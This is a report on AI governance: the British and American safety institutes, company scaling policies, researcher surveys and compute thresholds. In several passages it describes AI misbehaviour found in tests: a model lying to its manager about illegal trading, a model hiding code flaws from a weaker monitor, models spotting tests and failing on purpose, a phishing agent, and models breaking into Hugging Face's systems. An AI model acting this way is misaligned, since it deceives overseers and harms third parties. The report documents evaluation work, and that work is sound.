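Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, which later appointed Christiano as head of AI safety. The American and British governments signed an agreement on joint testing in April 2024, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

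The institutes published two joint tests that year, one in November of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Both tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. The American institute found that o1 solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%), while the best earlier model it used for comparison solved 14 (35%). A difference of four challenges suggests progress but is too small to count for much in a decision about a release.

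Even so, the testing arrangements had changed since 2023. OpenAI had invited ARC as one of many advisers, whereas the two institutes had agreements with the companies and could publish findings under a government's name.

### What the institutes copied

*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* set out the British institute's agenda in February 2024. Much of that agenda matches the list of dangerous capabilities from nine months earlier.

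| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | British institute, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Cyberattacks |
| Weapons acquisition | Chemical and biological misuse |
| Self-proliferation | Systems that create copies of themselves online |
| Deception, persuasion and manipulation | Systems that persuade or deceive people |
| AI development | Systems that create AI models more capable than themselves |
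| Long-horizon planning | Agents that make longer-term plans |
| Resistance to malicious users | Strength of safeguards |
| Political strategy | No separate item |
| Situational awareness, such as recognising a test | No separate item |
| No separate item | Bias and other direct effects on people and society |

There is a strong case that earlier work shaped the content of policy on self-copying. It is an unusual thing for a government to test for, ARC had worked on it since 2022, and the taskforce had named that work when it took ARC on as a partner. The overlap on cyberattacks and weapons is weak evidence of influence, since any security agency would have thought of them.

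The institute also copied OpenAI's working arrangements from 2022 by seeking access to models before release and bringing in outside specialists. ARC Evals, which became independent and took the name METR at the end of 2023, supplied material for the Bletchley demonstrations. In one, an agent received a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. It researched him accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website.

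Two other safety organisations contributed experiments. Apollo Research built a simulated trading company, in which a model acted on an illegal tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. Redwood Research had one model hide flaws in code and a weaker model look for them. The weaker model missed about half of the flaws.

The taskforce had been building its research team for only four months when the summit began, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, so it could hardly have designed all these demonstrations from nothing. Without ARC, Britain would probably still have had a taskforce, because ministers had announced the money for other purposes. The taskforce would probably still have tested for cyberattacks and weapons, but it would have had less to show at Bletchley and less reason to ask whether a model could copy itself.

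### What they had to invent

A government that wants to test every important model needs a standard testing procedure, and the small teams of 2022 had none to offer. The British institute's early work shows some of what was missing. With Trail of Bits, it studied whether language models helped novices carry out cyberattacks, but it relied on experts' judgement and had no comparison group of novices working without a model. Its researchers also gave successive models 101 microbiology questions and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, but it is hard to judge danger from a score of 60% without knowing how a biologist, or a would-be attacker with a search engine, would do on the same questions.

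The AI Safety Institute developed baselines, which are scores from people or earlier models, for comparison. It planned studies in which some people do a task with an AI model and others do it with ordinary tools. Such studies come closest to measuring how much danger a model adds, but they are slow, and their designers have to find tasks that resemble a harmful act without being one.

Time was the other problem, since companies do not delay releases for long. The institute devised three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two testing by hand. If they show a large jump in capability, outside experts work on the model for several weeks. The scheme depends on the quick tests catching whatever the slow ones would, and the institute described whether they do as an open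 scientific question.

The institute also wrote Inspect, a free software package for running tests, and began to map the routes from a capability to harm so that it could define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. In 2022 ARC had wanted companies to make promises that depended on such thresholds, but neither ARC nor the institute had yet worked out where most of them should be.

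### New names and narrower missions

Both institutes have changed their names. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

This ended a line of work that drew little on the AI safety field. A year earlier the institute had described a model that gave careers advice to fictional teenagers. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, but only 13% of the time to the same teenager with less affluent parents.

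In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept it at NIST as industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also tasked it with assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. Both institutes had now dropped "safety" from their names, but they kept the tests most closely related to national security.

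In April 2026, the British institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* on an Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use. The model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, a level at which no model had succeeded before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps.

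The model made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company. The result was still an advance on GPT-4, which struggled to exploit a single flaw when testers tried it in 2022.

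ARC's method is therefore still in force in Britain, which is the highest grade of uptake. The American case is weaker because, although pre-release testing continues, the centre's new mission is less clearly linked to ARC's particular concern with self-copying.

### Objections to relying on the tests

A test can reveal a dangerous capability, but failing to find one does not prove that a model is safe. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. Earlier tests would have underestimated its abilities. The British institute says in its 2024 approach that it does not aim to designate any system as safe, and it considers the science too young for certification.

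ARC Evals had a more modest use in mind. If a model fails at basic steps towards replication even with plenty of help, there is a simple argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in that way. This argument works for weak models but fails once models start to pass the tests. A developer then needs another argument, for instance that strong security confines the model, or that the model reliably does what people intend. Capability tests cannot establish either, and Shevlane and colleagues expected tests of a model's inclinations to be the hardest to build. In hacking, the 2026 result suggests that the simple argument already no longer holds.

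Another weakness is that companies take part by choice. OpenAI decided in 2022 and 2023 which versions ARC could see and whether it could fine-tune them, and a company can set similar limits for a government. The British institute describes itself as a secondary check rather than a regulator, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It argues that it offers companies things they lack, including knowledge of national security threats and an independent view of their safeguards. That gives careful companies a reason to cooperate, but does little to make careless ones take part. To address this, the 2023 proposal called for compulsory audits and a minimum period for testing before release, but voluntary agreements include neither.

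The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues treated this mostly as a future danger, and likened developers who train a model to pass to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models recognise tests by showing them a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, against 92% for a group of humans.

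The British institute keeps its methods confidential, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Secrecy helps less if the model notices that a test scenario is artificial. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, study the model's internal workings as well as its answers, or fine-tune it on similar tasks to make it harder for the model to keep failing on purpose. Fine-tuning requires a kind of access that OpenAI did not give ARC in 2023.

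## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy for deciding how to act on the results of dangerous-capability tests of its own models. In it, Anthropic named levels of capability, explained how it would test for them, and promised what it would do if a model reached one, up to halting the model's training. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power.

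A company has good reason to promise early, because if it waits until a model is finished, it will have a product ready to sell when it decides whether to halt. ARC Evals (now METR), which helped design the policy, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). People who expected a catastrophe and people who thought it too early to worry could both support such a policy, because it would require a halt only if tests found something dangerous. ARC Evals added that this works only if the tests are accurate enough.

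### One threshold, from test to consequence

Anthropic (2023) modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 and defined Level 3 in detail. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, beyond the risk already posed by search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks it developed in consultation with ARC Evals.

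Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Because a model could become dangerous between tests, Anthropic aimed for the tests to trigger while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

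Suppose the alarm level is 1 unit of effective compute and danger begins at 6. A model tested just below 1 unit raises no alarm. The next test, just below 4 units, does raise one. At that point, effective compute would still have to grow by half to reach the danger point. But if danger began at 3 units, the model would pass that point before the next test.

After an alarm, Anthropic could continue training if it already had Level 3 security. If it did not, it would pause and check whether the test had been too sensitive. After a false alarm, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, it would keep training paused until the security was ready. If the model had already passed the true threshold, staff would lock down its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it, and executives would meet to decide whether to delete them.

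Level 3 security had to make theft by criminals or terrorists unlikely and theft by a state expensive. Separately, Anthropic could release a model only if world-class experts had tried, probably for dozens of hours on each subject, and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

In October 2024, after 13 months, Anthropic turned the self-copying threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests but no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, because it had decided that the abilities on the list did not call for Level 3. Anthropic also admitted to some lapses under the first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some tests. In one subject, it had not designed the tests around the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged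 that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024, but the testing schedule offers much less protection without a reliable buffer.

### An idea from 2022, a text from 2023

The idea of such promises is older than ChatGPT. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. That promise depended on a rival's progress and involved no test of OpenAI's own models. ARC's hiring notice from before December 2022 was a much closer precedent because it tied a company's promise to what its own models could do, but it only sketched the idea. The safety levels, testing intervals and response steps in Anthropic's policy date from 2023.

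The people who wrote these policies already knew each other. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders, and ARC's team had tested an Anthropic model. METR credits Christiano with much of the framework's intellectual content, and Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, with help on framing and language. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework that inspired it. The policy took effect on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published its own explanation, so Anthropic must have worked from conversations and drafts.

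Relationships substituted for a finished document at Anthropic, whose leaders already shared the AI safety field's concerns. The company had a policy in force less than ten months after ChatGPT's release. NIST took much longer to produce its framework, but Anthropic could commit itself to a policy without anyone else's agreement.

Because it worked quickly, Anthropic left Level 4 and everything above it undefined, and it compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". Without ARC Evals, Anthropic would probably still have written some kind of safety policy, since its July commitments to the White House overlapped heavily with its Level 2 measures, but it would have been much less likely to include a threshold for self-copying.

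### From one company to sixteen

Politicians began using the term "responsible scaling" almost immediately. By 26 September, ARC Evals could cite a speech by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and a press release from a Californian state senator that discussed the idea. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading AI companies for their safety policies. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, welcomed the government's support for the approach and repeated the company's promise to pause.

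OpenAI published its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic later took credit for encouraging both. The dates are consistent with that claim, but the British request had also given the two companies a reason to put a policy in writing.

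At the Seoul summit that May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's list of signatories included most leading American developers, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Those without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would name the thresholds at which it considered a risk "intolerable". According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more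 organisations had joined by February 2025.

Eight months after one company promised to pause, 16 companies had made broadly the same promise. Each signatory chose its own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise by setting them high.

### When models reached the thresholds

Anthropic first activated its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. They included classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. The company thus took on a real burden because of a threshold it had set for itself, which is the best evidence that such policies can change behaviour.

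Anthropic found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution. In the same month, it narrowed its Level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

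OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

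On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model to receive this rating from OpenAI. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, but only after other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The pause therefore cannot be attributed to the threshold alone.

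OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the rating, with its most advanced hacking abilities reserved for selected testers. This was consistent with the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient, and no outside body had to agree with that judgment. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

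In November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In August, two weeks before Astra got its rating, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

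In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that general promise on 24 February 2026. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Both situations involve "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

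| Situation when safeguards are not ready | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No promise to delay |

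The last row describes the most likely kind of race, in which Anthropic now promises openness instead. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, admit when its models pose significant risks, and explain why it is going ahead. If its justification rests largely on other companies' models being dangerous too, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. It has also promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those of Level 3.

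Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. The security needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". It argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

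In 2023 ARC Evals had already discussed the risk that cautious companies would slow down while competitors rushed ahead, and had suggested an exception for that situation. A company using the exception would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, for emergencies such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe.

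*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written from an Anthropic insider's perspective, says that the company could always revise the policy and that people could easily get the mistaken impression that it had bound itself permanently. The wording did allow revision, but a pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes expensive gives outsiders little to rely on.

Anthropic is still free to pause, and it has since delayed a model though no pledge required it to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

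### Self-set rules as a draft for law

According to *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)*, critics objected from the start that the policies relieved pressure for regulation, amounted to promissory notes, and shifted the burden of proof. Such a policy lets a company keep training until a test reveals danger, but the critics wanted the company to show first that a model was safe. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the whole industry move towards the critics' view by asking developers to make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

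Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued for the policies in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He said that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while a scaling policy was concrete enough to adopt immediately. ARC Evals was more modest, calling the policies a first step that could not replace regulation. It hoped companies would work out the details in practice, and regulators could later copy the companies' procedures and hire the people who had run them.

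Part of that hope came true. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the code of practice under the EU AI Act all call for leading developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the company policies as a foundation for these rules, and Anthropic makes a similar claim. Both organizations belong to the circle that developed the idea, so neither is a disinterested source, but the rules closely resemble the company policies, which came first.

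The laws have not made the original promises binding. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called this document weaker than the scaling policy and objected that nothing in it is binding on the models Anthropic uses internally. In his November post, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable.

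## Trend data, expert surveys and forecasts in government documents

In 2023 governments wanted to know how fast AI as a whole was advancing and how worried its researchers were. People had been collecting data on both for years. The British government used two of these collections in its paper for the Bletchley summit, a dataset on the computing power used for AI systems since 1952 and a survey of machine-learning researchers.

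The work on computing power and the expert survey both had roots in the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy funded Jaime Sevilla, who led the computing power work, and his co-author Lennart Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, is a small research group in Berkeley that studies the long-term effects of AI.

Two better-known sources were also available. Stanford University has published the AI Index every year since 2017, with figures on AI research, test scores, investment and legislation. On the forecasting website Metaculus, members assign probabilities to precisely worded questions. The site combines their answers and scores each member once the outcome is known. This scoring gives Metaculus an advantage over surveys for short-term questions, but nobody can yet score a forecast about human-level AI.

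### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers often don't publish this number, so researchers estimate it, either by counting the operations the model's design requires or by multiplying the speed of the hardware by the training time. For example, a company might train a model on 1,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. If each chip can do 100 trillion operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, the total is 1,000 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million × 0.4, or about 10²³ operations.

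*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of the compute used to train 123 milestone systems and fitted trend lines to them.

| Systems | Number | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |

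The large-scale group consists of systems that big companies trained on unusually large budgets, starting with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Sevilla and colleagues chose these systems by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule. They warned that other readings of the data were possible and that the slower growth in this group might be noise.

Earlier estimates had disagreed widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months from only 15 systems. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had nearly stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla's team attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting a single trend line to two different groups of systems. Later in 2022 Sevilla and several of his co-authors founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that has maintained and extended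 the dataset since.

### Asking researchers about extinction

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. The survey closed on 3 August 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out.

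Much of the survey is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents each gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. The team fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% chance by 2059.

One of the survey's several questions about catastrophe asked respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of such machines, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) lines up every respondent's answers to show how widely they varied. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

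AI Impacts put two more direct questions to smaller groups chosen at random. It asked 149 people for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was 5%. It asked another 162 people for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, although the outcome cannot be more probable from loss of control alone than from all AI-related causes together.

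### What the British government used

The UK government (2023) published its paper on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, with a notice that the paper did not represent government policy. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

The UK government's paper *Frontier AI* relies heavily on Epoch in its account of recent progress. It includes an Epoch timeline of AI achievements and an Epoch chart of the compute behind OpenAI's models, and it cites Epoch researchers on training costs, better algorithms and the supply of training text. None of the 103 notes to its chapters on present and future capabilities refers to the AI Index or Metaculus.

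The government wrote that in some surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. The 2035 date is cautious, since AI Impacts' average forecast in 2022 had reached 10% by 2029. The sentence with this forecast also mentioned that people had criticised the surveys, and a note gave their response rates and warned of possible bias. The note counts 734 respondents in 2022, four fewer than AI Impacts reported. The government then added that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match human performance in general within twenty years.

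The government was less careful with the figure for compute. It wrote that the compute used in training had grown over the past decade "by a factor of 55 million", and cited Sevilla's paper and a later study of training costs. The number does not appear in the main text of Sevilla's paper. Sevilla's team found a doubling time of 5.6 months for all systems since 2010. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of about 2.8 million in ten years and 55 million in twelve. The team studied the twelve years from 2010 to 2022, so someone seems to have calculated the growth over that whole period and mistakenly described it as growth over a decade.

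The government's notes support this explanation. According to one, spending on compute for the most advanced models had been growing by about 200% a year, while the cost of compute fell by about 30% a year. At those rates, the amount of compute would grow by a factor of about 4.3 each year (3 ÷ 0.7), or about 2 million over ten years.

If this explanation is right, the government overstated a decade's growth by a factor of about twenty. The British paper also left out that Sevilla's team had found slower growth among the largest systems since 2015, and that the team doubted whether it had separated those systems correctly from the rest. These omissions mattered because the paper was about the most capable models, which usually need the most compute.

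The error probably did little harm, because the government used the number only to illustrate that growth had been very fast, and 3 million would have worked just as well.

Other people soon left out the caveats that the government did include. The government called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" in a passage reproduced in *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"*. But Stuart Armstrong of the start-up Aligned AI, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, credited the government with the "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. His company was working on that problem, which gave him a reason to read the paper that way.

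The survey's results have also changed in later citations. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the median expert in the AI Impacts survey answered 2061 and "10% answered 2026". But 2061 is the year the average forecast from the 2016 survey reached 50%, and the 10% appears to be a probability rather than a share of the experts.

### The dispute over the survey

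Critics of the survey mainly complain that few people answered it, that fewer answered the questions about extinction, and that those who did may have been unusually worried. Grace replied in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from a larger survey she ran in 2023.

Her reply to the complaint about small numbers is convincing. Few people answered each version of the extinction question because AI Impacts had shown each one to a random part of the sample, not because respondents had skipped it in disgust or boredom. In 2023, people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, on average. The median of a random group of 149 could still easily be off by a few points, but there is no reason to expect it to be off in a particular direction.

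A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress". The introduction to the 2022 questionnaire was similar and did not mention extinction. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page, so few can have quit in protest when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

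Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little. They had no obvious reason to use a survey to raise the alarm, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. If most researchers thought the risk was negligible, it would take a very odd pattern of non-response to produce that result. Grace accepts that some bias remains likely. People from the AI safety field were probably keener than others to take part, and women replied about two thirds as often as the average.

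The more serious problem is that answers depend on how the team words a question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results of the 2023 survey and several tests of wording:

- Asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, respondents reached a 50% chance in 2047. Asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, they reached it in 2116.
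- People who named the year for a given probability put human-level AI 17 years away. People who gave the probability for a given year put it 34 years away.
- The question about losing control again produced a higher median than the broader question about extinction, 10% against 5%.

In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the higher estimate for the narrower question might be noise. That is hard to maintain after 2023, when the mean was again higher for the narrower question (19.4%, from 661 people) than for the broader one (16.2%, from 1,321 people). Its other explanation, that a specific story makes an event seem more likely, is more plausible.

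Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues argue that such examples would probably not lower AI researchers' estimates very far, because AI researchers are more used to numbers and those who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. But they did not test this by showing AI researchers the odds of other rare events first, which is the test that would matter most for the 5% figure.

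The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but poor evidence of how likely extinction is. Grace herself makes a similarly limited claim, that the survey disproves a common assumption that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk.

### What changed after 2022

The 2023 survey went to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. AI Impacts ran it again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

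| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 after exclusions |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

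ChatGPT's arrival made researchers expect human-level AI much sooner, but it hardly changed their estimates of the danger. Their answers to both extinction questions were almost the same in the autumn 2023 survey as in the summer 2022 one. The average probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Politicians began to talk about extinction in 2023, but much of the researchers' concern predated ChatGPT, and there is no sign in the survey that they had just become more alarmed as a group.

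The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump this much when fairly few of them change their minds. The response rate also fell by a third, so part of the rise may come from a change in who replied. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team samples from.

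These forecasts go out of date quickly. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. When the 2023 survey appeared in a journal, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented it as current news, although its answers were also out of date by then.

The trend in compute has held up better. In 2024 Epoch estimated that the training compute of the most advanced models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. That is close to the factor of 4.3 that Sevilla's team had found for ordinary systems, and about twice what it had found for the largest ones. The team suspected that the slower growth among the largest systems might be noise, and that now looks justified.

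### Deciding or supporting

The UK government seems to have made its main decisions before it assembled the data. It had already set up its taskforce and called the summit when it published the paper. Its press release from the next day, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes the paper as something to "inform discussions" at the summit. The paper's introduction shows this order even more clearly, because it states that the government believes more research into AI risk is necessary, says it will explain why, and adds that the paper concentrates on evidence for risks.

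Officials may have seen the same figures months earlier, before the decisions were made, but there is no documented link between either source and the taskforce or the summit. This report therefore grades both sources as "cited", the lowest level of uptake. The discussion paper created no rule or procedure that they could have been built into.

Officials would still have had other figures without this groundwork. The British paper also cited the 2016 survey of researchers' opinions, another survey that academics ran in 2019, and OpenAI's 2018 estimate of compute growth. That estimate's doubling time of 3.4 months, continued for ten years, would have produced growth of about 42 billion times, a far more misleading figure than 55 million. The new dataset probably made the government's account of progress more accurate, despite the error, but probably didn't change its policy.

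The influence of such data is harder to trace outside Britain because laws and presidential orders seldom cite the research behind them. President Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act both set legal thresholds based on training compute, which Sevilla's team had measured, but neither cites the team's dataset.

Britain now also has its own trend data. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's staff can directly measure what a model can do, whereas in October 2023 officials had to infer much of this from how much compute developers had used.

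## Computing-power thresholds in US and EU rules

Governments have also set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal or reporting duties apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵. Researchers had argued for years that governments could use computing power to regulate AI, but these two numbers seem to date from 2023.

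### Why researchers looked at chips

Training a large AI model requires data, algorithms and computing power. A company can copy data and algorithms in seconds without anyone noticing, but computing power comes from chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power, so a government can find and count them. Few companies can make these chips. In 2022 Nvidia designed most of the chips used for large models, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the best of them, and only ASML of the Netherlands sold the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over any one of these companies could affect nearly every large AI project.

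Compute also gives a rough idea of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model makes fewer prediction errors as developers add compute, data and parameters, and that the improvement follows a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical skills improve less smoothly. For example, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² operations. A regulator who knows how much compute a developer used can therefore make a reasonable guess at the model's general ability, but cannot tell which particular skills it has.

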